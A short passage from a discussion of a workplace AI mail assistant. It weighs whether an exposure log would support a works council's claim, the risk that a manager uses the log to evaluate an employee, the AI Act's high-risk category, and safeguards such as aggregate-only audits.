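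An exposure log would strengthen the council's claim. A log that shows whether technicians' notes reach Dana can also show when she opened each one, and her manager could use that to evaluate her. If the manager did, the assistant could also fall into the AI Act's high-risk category. The employer and the works council could agree in advance that auditors get totals for groups of senders, that nobody uses the log to assess individuals, and that the council sees the results of every audit. The council also represents the technicians, so they would have a say that they lack as senders of mail.
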